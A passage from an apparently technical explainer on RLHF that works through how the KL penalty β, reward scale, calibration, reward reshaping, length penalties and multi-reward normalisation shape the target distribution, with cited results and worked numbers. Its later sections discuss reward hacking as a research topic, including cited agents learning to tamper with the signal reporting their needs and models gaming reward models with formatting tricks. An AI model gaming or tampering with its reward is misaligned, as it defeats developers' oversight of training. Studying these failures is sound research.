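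They looked for the extreme case in two small open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, by sampling two responses to each prompt and comparing their probabilities under the reference model. One response usually had nearly all of the pair's combined probability, whereas the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect length is responsible, because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and shrinks exponentially as the response gets longer.

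That explanation weakens the argument somewhat. The probability of one exact wording is different from the probability of an opinion, which may be worded in thousands of ways. A model could recommend tea half the time even though each paragraph about tea is far less likely than the single word "coffee". To find out whether minority views vanish, we would have to add up the probabilities of all the responses that express them.

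The alternative that Xiao and colleagues propose starts from the target they want, exp(r(x, y)) divided by its sum over all responses, with no reference model in it. They ask which regulariser R(π), added to the reward, has this distribution as its optimum. The answer must satisfy

π·R″(π) + 2R′(π) + 1/π = 0

and its solutions are −log π plus terms that don't affect the optimum, so the method maximises reward plus entropy. The entropy coefficient has to be exactly 1, which makes the method even more dependent on having the reward in log-odds.

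On OPT-1.3B, the plain version produced unreadable text. Its perplexity, roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing among at each step, was 2,343.56, compared with 7.24 with the KL penalty. This is because almost all possible strings are gibberish. OPT's vocabulary has 50,272 tokens, so even if sensible English allowed 1,000 choices at every step, 100-token strings would outnumber the sensible ones by a factor of about e³⁹². The reward model would have to score sensible text about 390 units above gibberish just to give sensible text half the probability. On Llama-2-7B, the perplexity rose only from 5.48 to 7.15, which suggests that training stayed far from the stated optimum.

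Xiao and colleagues fix this by bringing back the reference model as a filter. Responses with a reference probability above a threshold get the entropy bonus, and the rest get the usual KL penalty. The divergence between the model's pairwise preferences and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B. The experiments also varied the scale of that reward model, because Xiao and colleagues think r/β may estimate the true reward better than r does. They aim to match preferences only on prompts without a single correct answer. A model shouldn't give a wrong solution to an equation a quarter of the time just because a quarter of annotators picked it.

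### Correcting an overconfident reward model

Preference units are only as accurate as the reward model's predicted probabilities. Suppose the scores of two outputs differ by log 9, so the reward model predicts a 90% preference for the higher-scoring one, but people choose it only 75% of the time. The correct gap is log 3, half as large. A run with β = 1 then multiplies the odds in its favor by 9 instead of the intended 3. If all gaps are too large by the same factor c, the overconfident reward model is equivalent to a calibrated one with its scores multiplied by c.

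The training objective uses only differences between scores, so it leaves their zero point unconstrained. It does constrain their scale on the training data, because doubling every difference changes the predicted probabilities and therefore the loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) attributes poor calibration to an unconstrained absolute scale, but the problem arises when a network fits its training comparisons too closely and is then less reliable on new ones.

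Accuracy can't show whether a reward model's scale is right, because multiplying all scores by a positive number leaves every ranking the same. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) examined reward models on a popular benchmark and found that calibration correlated strongly, though not perfectly, with accuracy. A good benchmark score is therefore some reason to trust the scale, but it doesn't replace a direct check.

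The check needs comparisons that the reward model hasn't trained on, with the two outputs in random order. One fits

P(first preferred) = σ(a·(r₁ − r₂) + b)

by logistic regression, a procedure known as Platt scaling. The offset b picks up any habit of favouring whichever output comes first. The slope a is the correction, and in the example above it is 0.5. One can then multiply the reward by a, or leave it alone and divide β by a, so that β = 2 gives the intended factor of 3. *WildReward* (2026) shows the fitting step on a standard benchmark. Its researchers fitted a and b to the score margins on half of the data and tested on the other half, where confidence and accuracy differed by 2.76 percentage points on average. They used the fit to measure calibration and did not set β with it.

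A single slope averages over prompts and people. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* notes that the same score can mean different things for a coding question and a creative one, and that the fit goes out of date as reinforcement learning changes the outputs. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) learns a separate temperature for each group of annotators with shared values and divides the reward gap by it.

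Labelling quality also affects the scale. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked annotators to pick the best of four texts. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time on sentiment and summarisation, but they agreed with the hired annotators only 38% of the time on sentiment, where guessing would give 25%. Careless choices pull the observed odds toward 1:1 and shrink the correct reward gaps, so the same β gives a weaker tilt. Log-odds measure how reliably people choose one output over another, which doesn't always match how much better it is. A spelling mistake that everyone notices can produce a larger gap than a serious factual error that most people miss.

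### A target pass rate

With pass/fail rewards, one can skip preferences and ask how often the model should pass. Let A₁ be the reference model's pass rate on a prompt and A₀ = 1 − A₁ its failure rate. The target multiplies the weight of every passing output by e^λ and leaves failing outputs as they were, so the odds of passing become e^λ·A₁/A₀. Setting these odds equal to μ/(1 − μ), where μ is the desired pass rate, gives Dymetman's formula:

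λ(μ) = log(μ/(1 − μ)) + log(A₀/A₁)

The table gives the corresponding β = 1/λ, along with the KL divergence from the reference at a 90% target.

| Reference pass rate A₁ | β for 90% | β for 99% | KL at 90% (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 1.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.455 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| 0.9 | infinite (no tilt) | 0.42 | 0 |

Reaching the same target pass rate requires very different values of β depending on how strong the base model is. Dymetman therefore argues that comparing base models at a fixed β confounds the target pass rate with the strength of the base model. A target pass rate is also easy to explain to someone who has never heard of KL divergence.

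The formula is for rewards of 0 and 1. If a pass is scored +1 and a failure −1, the gap is 2 and every β in the table doubles. Training software that normalises rewards also changes the gap.

The formula requires an estimate of A₁, which Dymetman suggests computing from a batch of base model samples. This estimate is usually precise enough. If 10 of 100 samples pass, the standard error of the log-odds is about 0.33, and a β chosen for a 90% pass rate would typically produce a pass rate between 87% and 93%. If none of the 100 pass, the estimate of A₁ is zero and the formula gives an infinite λ, so it is sensible to draw more samples or find easier prompts.

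The formula applies to one prompt at a time, so applying it to the average pass rate of a collection of prompts can give the wrong β. For example, if the reference passes 10% of the time on half of the prompts and 90% on the others, its average is 50%, and the table gives β = 0.455 for a 90% target. At that β, the hard prompts reach 50% and the easy ones 98.8%, for an average of only 74%. Raising the average to 90% requires a β of about 0.28, which brings the hard prompts to 80%. Anyone using this method on a real training set should therefore estimate A₁ separately for each prompt and solve for the β that gives the right average.

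All these figures describe the target distribution. A network that can't represent that distribution may reach the desired pass rate by repeating a few safe answers. This failure becomes more likely as β falls.

### A budget for drift

Another approach is to limit how far the model may move from the reference and derive β from that limit. One maximises expected reward among all models whose KL divergence from the reference is at most K nats. The optimum is again p_λ, with λ just large enough for the divergence to reach K. Changing the reward's units does not change this optimum, as was also the case with soft actor-critic's automatic temperature.

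Drift measured in nats is easier to picture in terms of selection. Conditioning on an event with probability e^(−K) under the reference produces exactly K nats of drift, so 8 nats corresponds to keeping one output in about 3,000. Best-of-N, a common method that picks the highest-scoring of N samples, produces about log N − (N − 1)/N nats, which comes to 8 nats when N is 8,192.

If rewards under the reference follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, there is also a direct conversion. Tilting by exp(λr) raises the mean reward by λs² and leaves the spread as it was, at a cost of λ²s²/2 nats. A budget of K therefore gives

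β = s/√(2K), with a gain in expected reward of s·√(2K)

For rewards with standard deviation 1 and a budget of 8 nats, β is 0.25 and the gain is four standard deviations. Korbak and colleagues report that reward in one set of RLHF runs rose almost in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, which they list as unexplained. The normal approximation may help explain this, because it predicts that pattern if the model passes close to the targets for successively larger λ. Real rewards can have thinner or fatter tails than a normal distribution, which matters a lot at four standard deviations.

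Ziegler and colleagues used such a budget in some of their experiments. They had noticed that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. So they let a controller adjust β after each step:

e = (KL − KL_target)/KL_target, limited to the range −0.2 to 0.2

new β = old β × (1 + 0.1·e)

β rises when the model has drifted too far, which pulls it back, and falls when the model has drifted too little. Each step changes β by at most 2%, so compensating for a tenfold increase in reward takes about 117 steps. A run of two million samples in batches of 1,024 is long enough for this, since it has nearly 2,000 steps.

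The controller makes runs comparable, but it may also hide evidence that a run missed its target. A given reward and β define a single target distribution, which has a single KL divergence from the reference. If two runs with the same reward and β end at very different KL divergences, at least one has missed the target. Holding both to 8 nats removes this difference without bringing either closer to the optimum, since many distributions lie 8 nats from the reference.

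A controller can also react too late. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports a run that started with a β of 0.05, in which the reward began to fall halfway through. By then the model had drifted so far that the penalty outweighed the reward. The same algorithm reached a higher reward without any KL control, but the model drifted much further.

These controllers have since become less common. In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert describes a return to small fixed values, such as the β of 0.05 in the open-instruct training code, or to no penalty at all. He lists the 2026 recipes for GLM-5 and for Moonshot AI's Kimi models among those without a penalty. For TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and his co-workers found that a small penalty made collapse less severe but lowered the reward, and they chose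 β = 0. A run without a penalty has no target p_λ, so nobody can convert its KL curve into a scale, although the curve can still show that something has gone wrong.

Adaptive β does survive in a different form in training on preference pairs. If p_β is the target at β, the target at β/c is proportional to

π_ref(y|x)·(p_β(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))^c

so a model that has reached one target contains the information needed for all the others. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) applies an approximation of this to the model during training, and uses it to choose a separate β for each pair at almost no extra cost. The price is that the finished model no longer has one β that an outsider could interpret.

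The size of K still has to be chosen. A reward model only approximates what people want, and beyond some point more optimisation raises its score but makes the outputs worse. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) relates that point to the amount of preference data. In the paper's model, each response has a true reward drawn from a normal distribution, and a dataset of M comparisons covers at most 2M responses. If a fraction p of them are relevant to a given prompt, the best anyone can do is pick the best of about 2pM candidates. A budget of K nats is like choosing among e^K candidates, so raising K beyond roughly log(pM) gains nothing.

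Ten times as many comparisons would therefore justify about 2.3 more nats. The rule gives how the budget grows, but not its size, because p is a stylised quantity that nobody can measure directly. The model also assumes that comparisons provide no information about responses outside the dataset, whereas a real reward model is meant to generalise to them.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgement. They trained much smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons, optimised against those models, and recorded the highest true reward they reached. The theory predicts that this maximum grows with the square root of log M. For the smallest reward model, that curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57% for growth in proportion to M. Growth in proportion to log M explained 99.0%, so the test couldn't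 distinguish it from the predicted curve. The results support the claim that more data adds very little room for optimisation, but they measure the height of the peak, not whether it occurs at the recommended budget.

### Predicting the target before training

It's also possible to calculate what a given β would do without training anything. One draws S outputs from the reference model for a prompt, scores them, and gives output i the weight

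w_i = exp(λr_i) / Σ_j exp(λr_j)

The reference probabilities don't appear because sampling has already accounted for them. The weighted sample approximates p_λ, and three sums describe it:

- expected reward: Σ w_i·r_i
- KL divergence from the reference: Σ w_i·log(S·w_i)
- effective sample size: 1/Σ w_i², which is S when all weights are equal and 1 when a single output has everything

Repeating this for a grid of λ values takes almost no extra computation, since the samples and scores stay the same. For example, suppose a pool of 1,000 outputs has 500 with reward 0, 450 with reward 1 and 50 with reward 2, the same proportions as in the earlier four-answer example.

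| λ | β | Expected reward | KL (nats) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 0.55 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.20 | 668 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.34 | 0.80 | 247 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1.94 | 2.65 | 56 |

Someone with a KL budget or a target reward can use the table to choose β. Moving from λ = 2 to λ = 5 more than triples the drift and gains 0.60 in reward. The same weights can be used to average any other measurement of the outputs, such as length, pass rate or the score from a more expensive judge. The judge's score is especially useful because it can show where further optimisation against the reward model stops improving the outputs. Aouad and colleagues did this with 8,192 samples for each of 128 prompts, using their large reward model as the judge. Ziegler and colleagues had earlier used sampling to estimate the best possible trade-off between reward and KL, and plotted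 their trained models against it.

The method fails when the target is too far from the reference. On a pool of S outputs, the estimated KL divergence cannot exceed log S, the value it takes when one output has all the weight. This limit is 6.9 nats for a pool of 1,000 and 9.0 for 8,192. At a divergence of K nats, outputs typical of the target are around e^K times more likely under the target than under the reference, so the reference produces one roughly every e^K draws. A target at 20 nats would therefore need a pool of about 485 million outputs per prompt.

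Beyond this range, the estimates level off, so their error is easy to miss. With normally distributed rewards of standard deviation 1, the target at λ = 4 has an expected reward of 4 and a divergence of 8 nats. But the highest reward in a pool of 8,192 draws is typically only about 3.8, so no weighting of that pool can average 4. An effective sample size of only a few outputs usually means λ is too large for the pool.

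A large effective sample size does not guarantee an accurate prediction, however. Suppose the reference in the table also produces, once in 100,000 outputs, a strange text to which the reward model mistakenly gives a score of 10. A pool of 1,000 outputs will miss this text 99 times out of 100, and the row for λ = 2 will then be unchanged, with an expected reward of 1.34 and an effective sample size of 247. But the text has a weight of 10⁻⁵ × e²⁰, or about 4,850, while all other outputs together have a weight of 6.6, so the true target produces it 99.9% of the time, at a divergence of 11.5 nats. Pool reweighting is therefore most reliable when the reward has a known maximum that outputs in the pool already reach, as with a pass/fail check. For an unbounded reward model, it predicts the effect of β only to the extent that the pool contains the outputs that the model scores highest.

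## Reshaping a reward and combining several

Multiplying a reward changes the strength of the tilt by the same factor everywhere. Sometimes a developer wants to change it over only part of the range, for example to stop a few texts with freakishly high scores from taking over the target while still correcting bad answers. The usual method is to pass the reward through a nonlinear function f before training. The target is then

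p(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(f(r(x, y))/β)

This target multiplies the reference odds between two outputs by exp((f(r₁) − f(r₂))/β). When the two rewards are close, f(r₁) − f(r₂) is approximately f′(r)·(r₁ − r₂), where f′ is the slope of f. The effective inverse temperature is therefore f′(r)/β, which depends on the reward. For rewards further apart, the average slope between them replaces f′(r).

The target keeps the reference model's probability ratios between outputs where f is flat, and changes them sharply where f is steep. Outputs with equal rewards keep their ratios for any f. If f is increasing, applying it doesn't change a reward model's accuracy on human comparisons, so, as with a multiplier, measuring that accuracy can't detect the change in the target.

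### Common shapes

The table compares pairs of outputs whose raw rewards differ by 2, at β = 0.1. The last three columns give the factor by which the target multiplies the odds in favour of the better output. The quantile row assumes that rewards under the reference are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2.

| Reward used in training | Slope f′(r) | −5 and −3 | −1 and 1 | 3 and 5 |
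|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw r | 1 | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 4.9 × 10⁸ |
| r clipped to [−4, 4] | 1 inside, 0 outside | 22,000 | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 22,000 |
| 1 if r is above 0, otherwise 0 | 0, with a jump at 0 | 1 | 22,000 | 1 |
| tanh(r) | 1 − tanh²(r) | 1.05 | 4.1 × 10⁶ | 1.05 |
| Sigmoid σ(r) | σ(r)·σ(−r), at most 1/4 | 1.5 | 102 | 1.5 |
| Log-sigmoid log σ(r) | σ(−r) | 3.2 × 10⁸ | 22,000 | 1.5 |
| Quantile of r | density of reference rewards | 1.8 | 46 | 1.8 |

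Clipping a reward preserves the target's probability ratios between outputs whose rewards fall inside the limits. Outputs beyond the same limit return to their ratios under the reference model. A threshold restores the reference ratios among outputs on each side of a single point, so it turns any reward into a pass/fail check. Tanh and the sigmoid have a similar effect but flatten the reward gradually at both ends. The log-sigmoid flattens only high rewards, so very bad outputs still lose probability almost as fast as under the raw reward.

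The quantile transform replaces a reward with the fraction of reference outputs to the same prompt that score no higher. Multiplying the original reward by a positive number then has no effect, because ranks stay the same. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, use the fact that these quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the reference if rewards are continuous, so the normaliser Z is β·(e^(1/β) − 1) for every prompt. This gives β a more direct meaning than it has with any other shape in the table. For small β, outputs from the target beat, on average, a fraction 1 − β of reference outputs, and the target's KL divergence from the reference is about log(1/β) − 1 nats. These come to 90% and 1.3 nats at β = 0.1, and 99.7% and 4.8 nats at β = 0.003.

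Matrenok and colleagues estimated quantiles using 1 to 20 reference outputs per prompt. With only one, the estimate is always 0 or 1, so the reward is a threshold at that output's score. They also discuss taking the logarithm of the quantile q. The target is then proportional to π_ref·q^(1/β), which is the distribution of best-of-N sampling with N = 1/β + 1. For q near 1, log q is almost the same as q − 1, so the plain quantile reward has a similar target when β is small.

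Some choices steepen the reward at the top instead of flattening it. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet et al., 2026) analyses training that maximises the best reward among k samples instead of the average reward. With a KL penalty, the optimum is the standard target for a transformed reward whose slope is k·F(r)^(k−1), where F(r) is the fraction of the optimal model's outputs that score at most r. For k = 4, the slope is 0.004 at the tenth percentile, 0.5 at the median and 4 at the top. This suits a user who will keep only the best of four attempts, since a bad attempt then does little harm.

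With pass/fail rewards, the same objective multiplies the reward by k·(1 − p)^(k−1), where p is the optimal model's pass rate on the prompt. For k = 4, the multiplier is 2.9 on a prompt with p = 0.1 and 0.004 on one with p = 0.9. Hard prompts therefore get a much higher inverse temperature than easy ones, although β is the same for both.

Changing the KL penalty can have the same effect on the target distribution as reshaping the reward. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* showed that a forward-KL penalty gives a different target from the usual reverse-KL penalty, and *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the reward that would give the forward-KL target under reverse KL. That reward is −β·log(Z* − r), where Z* is a constant above the highest reward. The local inverse temperature is then 1/(Z* − r), which rises steeply as r approaches its maximum.

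### Length penalties

A length penalty subtracts an amount α from the reward r for each token, so the new reward depends on length as well as r. The inverse temperature for r remains 1/β, but the target also multiplies an output's weight by exp(−α/β) for every token. Two outputs keep their reference ratio only if r − α·length is the same for both. If they have equal r but different lengths, the target favors the shorter one more than the reference does.

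This factor can be very large. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with β = 0.02 and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. Without any other rescaling, a penalty of 4 per 100 tokens would divide an output's odds by e², about 7.4, for each extra token. The runs used GRPO, which also divides by a standard deviation, so the actual factor was different. The penalty shortened responses as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and gave fewer correct answers on TriviaQA, a test of open-ended factual questions. Its score on the multiple-choice test MMLU did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the original model's level.

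Lamparth and colleagues conclude that suppressing one bias redirects optimisation towards another. A simpler explanation may also apply, which is that a strong length penalty removes hedges and reasoning along with padding because they all take up tokens. In either case, the penalty was the cause, not reward training in general, because the researchers compared against runs without it.

They also point out that removing a bias changes the reward's scale. If length accounts for half of a reward's variance, subtracting its contribution reduces the standard deviation by about 29%. Comparing results before and after the correction at the same β therefore mixes the effect of removing the bias with the effect of a weaker overall tilt.

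### Conditioning on a good output

Most reshaping functions come from trial and error, but *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) derives one from a stated target. Wang and colleagues start with an event G, "the output is good", and want the model to sample from the reference distribution conditioned on G. This is the target at β = 1 if the reward is u = log P(G|x, y), as in Korbak and colleagues' example of inoffensive text.

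The next step is to define "good". Wang and colleagues choose a reference output for each prompt and call an output good if a person would prefer it to that one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of this is σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference output's reward. The transformed reward is therefore

u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x))

At other values of β, the target is equivalent to requiring that 1/β independent judges all prefer the output. The helpfulness experiments use values of β from about 0.02 (49 judges) to about 0.14 (7 judges).

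The transform has its greatest effect above the reference. Suppose two outputs score 3 and 5 above it. At β = 0.1, the raw reward multiplies the odds of the second output over the first by e²⁰, or about 485 million. The transformed rewards are −0.0486 and −0.0067, which give a factor of exp(0.419), or about 1.5. Ninety-five per cent of people would prefer the first output to the reference and 99.3% would prefer the second, so a small factor seems right if the reference output is already good. Wang and colleagues add that a learned reward model probably can't reliably distinguish between outputs that score this far above the reference.

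The reference reward determines where the flattening begins. If it is too high, nearly all outputs lie in the region where the log-sigmoid is almost straight, and the transform has almost no effect. If it is too low, the reward levels off while many answers are still poor. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues used the 85th percentile of rewards for the model's own outputs before reward training. To estimate this percentile, they sampled 64 outputs for each training prompt and trained two small predictors, one for the mean reward and one for the standard deviation. For harmlessness, they used the rewards of variations on "I can't answer that", which count as good enough.

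Centring shifts all the rewards for a prompt equally, so it affects the target only when a nonlinear function follows. When the researchers tested the parts separately on the helpfulness task, centring alone did not change the results, as the theory predicts, and the log-sigmoid without centring made them worse. A Bradley–Terry reward has an arbitrary zero, which may differ between prompts, so without centring the log-sigmoid bends at an arbitrary reward level.

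With a log-sigmoid transform, changing the reward's scale affects high and low scores differently. Doubling r − r_ref turns scores of 3 and 5 into 6 and 10, and the factor favoring the higher-scoring output falls from 1.5 to 1.02. For outputs that were 3 and 5 below the reference, that factor rises from about e^19.6 to e^40. No change of β can undo both effects, so an overconfident reward model needs correcting before the transform.

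Wang and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, which contain about 44,000 and 42,000 comparisons. They used half of each dataset to train a reward model with 220 million parameters, and the other half to train PaLM-2-XXS, a small Google model, for 20,000 steps of PPO. They repeated the PPO training for several values of β and compared models at equal KL divergence from the reference. Two judges, a larger reward model and a prompted PaLM 2, rated the outputs of models trained with the transformed reward higher at every divergence.

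In pairs of models with matched divergences, about 18 nats for helpfulness and 7 for harmlessness, the models trained on transformed rewards produced fewer outputs with very high or very low rewards. They also less often formatted answers as lists or told users to consult a professional, two tricks that earned high scores from the reward models.

This is good evidence that the shape itself has an effect, because the divergence was matched and a weaker tilt alone could not produce the difference. However, the larger reward model was trained on the same human comparisons as the one used in training, so the two probably share some errors. The models are also small by current standards, and more recent results are less favourable to the log-sigmoid when β is very low.

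### Several rewards at once

Developers often add several rewards together, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. With weights w_i, the target is

p(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(w₁r₁/β)·exp(w₂r₂/β)·…

Each weight w_i gives its reward a separate inverse temperature, w_i/β, so changing one weight changes the balance between the rewards. If a team adds a second reward and reduces the first reward's weight from 1 to 0.5 so that the weights still sum to one, it also halves the first reward's inverse temperature.

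Retraining a reward model can change the balance between rewards even if the weights stay the same. Suppose output A is more helpful than B by 1 point, and B is more harmless than A by 1.5. With a weight of 0.5 on each reward and β = 0.1, the target multiplies the odds of B over A by exp(0.5 × 0.5/0.1), about 12. Now suppose a retrained helpfulness model ranks every output in the same order but spreads its scores twice as widely. The helpfulness gap becomes 2, and the target multiplies the odds of A over B by about 12. A weight is therefore meaningful only for a particular version of a reward model, so replacing the model means checking the scale again.

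Adding raw rewards also lets success on one property make up for failure on another. In an example from Wang and colleagues, one output beats the reference output 90% of the time on each of two properties, while another wins 45% of the time on the first and 99% on the second. The log-odds add up to the same total for both outputs, so the summed raw rewards favour neither. If a log-sigmoid is applied to each reward before adding, the sum is the logarithm of the product of the two probabilities, which is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the balanced output and 0.45 × 0.99 = 0.45 for the other. At β = 1, the target distribution then multiplies the odds of the balanced output over the other by 1.8.

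This product is the probability that the output is good on both properties, if the two judgements are independent given the prompt and output. The sum of log-sigmoids then acts as a logical AND. The assumption fails if two reward models measure nearly the same thing. With two copies of one reward, the probability of being good on both is p, but the sum gives log p² instead of log p, which doubles that reward's inverse temperature.

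To test the combination, Wang and colleagues counted an output as a win if it beat the original model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Summed log-sigmoids outperformed the best weighted sum of raw rewards, both in PPO and when picking the best of up to 191 samples. The gain also appeared at low divergence, where there is little reward hacking, so it probably comes from the sum acting as a logical AND. They adjusted the balance between the two rewards by changing the reference rewards, not by weighting the transformed rewards. A reward with a lower reference levels off sooner and leaves more of the optimisation to the other.

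### Normalising each reward separately

*Decomposer* (2026), a paper on training a model to turn symbolic music into programs, notes that if rewards with different spreads are added before they are normalised, a high-variance reward can dominate the total whatever weights the developer intended. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), from NVIDIA, instead normalises each reward within the group of outputs sampled for a prompt and then adds the results. In the paper's example, two outputs are scored on two pass/fail rewards, and one output passes neither check. The usual GRPO calculation gives the other output a training signal of 0.71 whether it passes one check or both. GDPO gives it 0.71 for one and 1.41 for both.

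Separate normalisation also changes what the weights mean. Dividing the summed reward by its standard deviation scales all components by the same factor, so their balance remains w₁:w₂. Dividing each reward r_i by its own standard deviation s_i changes the balance to w₁/s₁:w₂/s₂, which varies between prompts because the standard deviations do. For example, if 8 of 16 outputs are correct and 15 of 16 are short enough, the standard deviations are about 0.52 and 0.25. At equal weights, being short enough then counts for about twice as much as being correct. Separate normalisation makes rewards on incompatible scales comparable, but it discards any meaningful units that a developer has carefully chosen.

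Liu and colleagues report that separate normalisation did better than GRPO on most of their tests. On tool use, Qwen2.5-1.5B reached an average accuracy of 32.8% with separate normalisation and 30.2% with GRPO. In mathematics, they trained DeepSeek-R1-1.5B to be correct and to stay under 4,000 tokens. Its accuracy on AIME, a competition test, was 29.8% before training, 29.4% after training with separate normalisation and 23.1% after training with GRPO. Separate normalisation therefore roughly preserved accuracy while reducing the proportion of overlong answers from 91.5% to 6.5%.

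Liu and colleagues varied the weight on length in a larger model and found that reducing it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect. The model clearly wrote longer answers only at 0.25. The formula for the target may explain this. At β = 0.01, for example, a length reward with weight 1 multiplies the odds of a short answer by e¹⁰⁰, and halving the weight still multiplies them by e⁵⁰. Either factor makes nearly every answer short, so lowering the weight has no visible effect until it is low enough for a noticeable share of answers to be long. Liu and colleagues attribute the result to length being the easier objective, which is compatible with this explanation.

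Giving the length reward only to correct answers did help. In the plain sum, a short wrong answer and a long correct one both score 1, so the target distribution keeps the reference model's odds between them. Under the conditional rule, the wrong answer scores 0. With separate normalisation, the larger model's AIME accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

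### Reshaping against reward hacking

Reshaping a reward moves the target distribution, often on purpose. One purpose is to limit reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a flaw in the reward. A ceiling on the reward limits the score that any flaw can produce. In the earlier example of a rare text that mistakenly scored 10, clipping the reward at 2 reduces that text's share of the target at β = 0.5 from 99.9% to 0.008%.

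The case for reshaping a reward is strongest when the reward has a heavy upper tail. If the probability of a score above t falls more slowly than exponentially, the average of exp(r/β) is infinite for every β, and the target distribution does not exist. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the measured reward can then rise greatly without real improvement, even under a KL constraint. Kwa and colleagues had identified this problem in 2024. Zhang and colleagues propose a stricter penalty, based on Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to large increases in an output's probability. A real model with a length limit has finitely many outputs, so its average is finite, but a few extreme scores may still dominate it. Bounding the reward removes the heavy tail that causes these problems.

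Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compare reward shapes most directly in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. They trained Gemma2-2B with PPO for one pass through the data at β = 0.005, then had another model compare its answers with those it gave before reward training. The scores are adjusted for length, and a score of 50% means no change.

| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
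| Raw | 0.1% |
| Standardised by running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0% |
| Log-sigmoid, centred on the 85th percentile | 47.6% |
| Rescaled to 0–1 by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid, centred on reference outputs | 70.8% |

Fu and colleagues conclude that a reward should be bounded and should rise quickly at first, then level off. Their sigmoid reward is the estimated probability that an output beats a reference output. Averaged over several reference outputs, it is a smooth version of the quantile reward. They found that this probability tracked an outside judge's verdicts up to about 0.8 and became less reliable above that, which is a good reason to flatten the reward at the top.

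But the table doesn't isolate the effect of shape, because all the runs used the same β. Rescaling by the minimum and maximum is linear at any given moment, so it only divides the reward by a large number, which is equivalent to raising β. If scores span 10 units, the effective β is 0.05. The sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4, so its local inverse temperature is at most 50, compared with 200 for the raw reward. The log-sigmoid's local inverse temperature approaches 200 as the reward falls far below its reference, and clipping's stays at 200 between limits that can rise with the model's scores. The two best methods may have done best largely because they weakened the tilt. Fu and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this, since raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 with the raw reward improved the win rate, much as lowering the ceiling did.

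Shape does seem to matter in longer training. In a second pass through the data, the model trained with minimum–maximum rescaling got worse, while the one trained with the sigmoid kept its win rate. The benefit also depends on the algorithm and the model. With GRPO on Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with the raw reward, while the sigmoid run ended near 62%. On Qwen3-4B, the raw-reward run finished slightly higher, at 84% against 81%. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the sigmoid adds little to the quality of the best checkpoint. Its main advantage is that training can stop at any point over a longer period and still produce a good model.

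A flawed reward can still be exploited when it is bounded. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) studied agents rewarded for reducing three internal needs, which limited their total reward. In both of the small grid worlds tested, the agents still learned to tamper with the signal that reported those needs. A bound limits the reward from an exploit, but the exploit may still be the easiest way to reach that limit. A bound also limits drift less than it may appear to. With a reward between 0 and 1 and β = 0.005, the target can still multiply the odds between two outputs by e²⁰⁰. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, recommends combining reshaping with limits on drift, since reshaping alone cannot withstand very aggressive optimisation.

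Reshaping is therefore a reasonable defence when a team chooses the new target and adjusts β to suit it. Wang and colleagues did this by using smaller values of β for the transformed reward to reach the same KL divergence. But an engineer can also change the target without noticing. Clipping scores at 5 to prevent numerical errors restores the relative probabilities that outputs above 5 had under the reference model, and replacing a raw reward with its sigmoid cuts the inverse temperature by at least a factor of four. To isolate the effect of the shape, one can train a second model on the raw reward, raising β until both models have the same KL divergence from the reference, and then compare the two.

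## Finding rescaling inside training software

A reward usually passes through several steps between the function that scores an output and the update that changes the model, and any of them may rescale it. Programmers add most of these steps to keep training stable, not to choose a target distribution. The effective inverse temperature for the raw reward is the product of all the factors that apply to the reward but not to the KL penalty, divided by β. A factor that applies to both terms, such as the learning rate, cancels.

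Reward whitening, a typical example, subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation. If raw rewards have a standard deviation of 2.5 and β is 0.05, whitening lowers λ on the raw reward from 20 to 1/(0.05 × 2.5) = 8. If one output's raw reward is 1 higher than another's, the target then multiplies the odds of the first over the second by about 3,000 instead of about 485 million.

### Following a reward through the code

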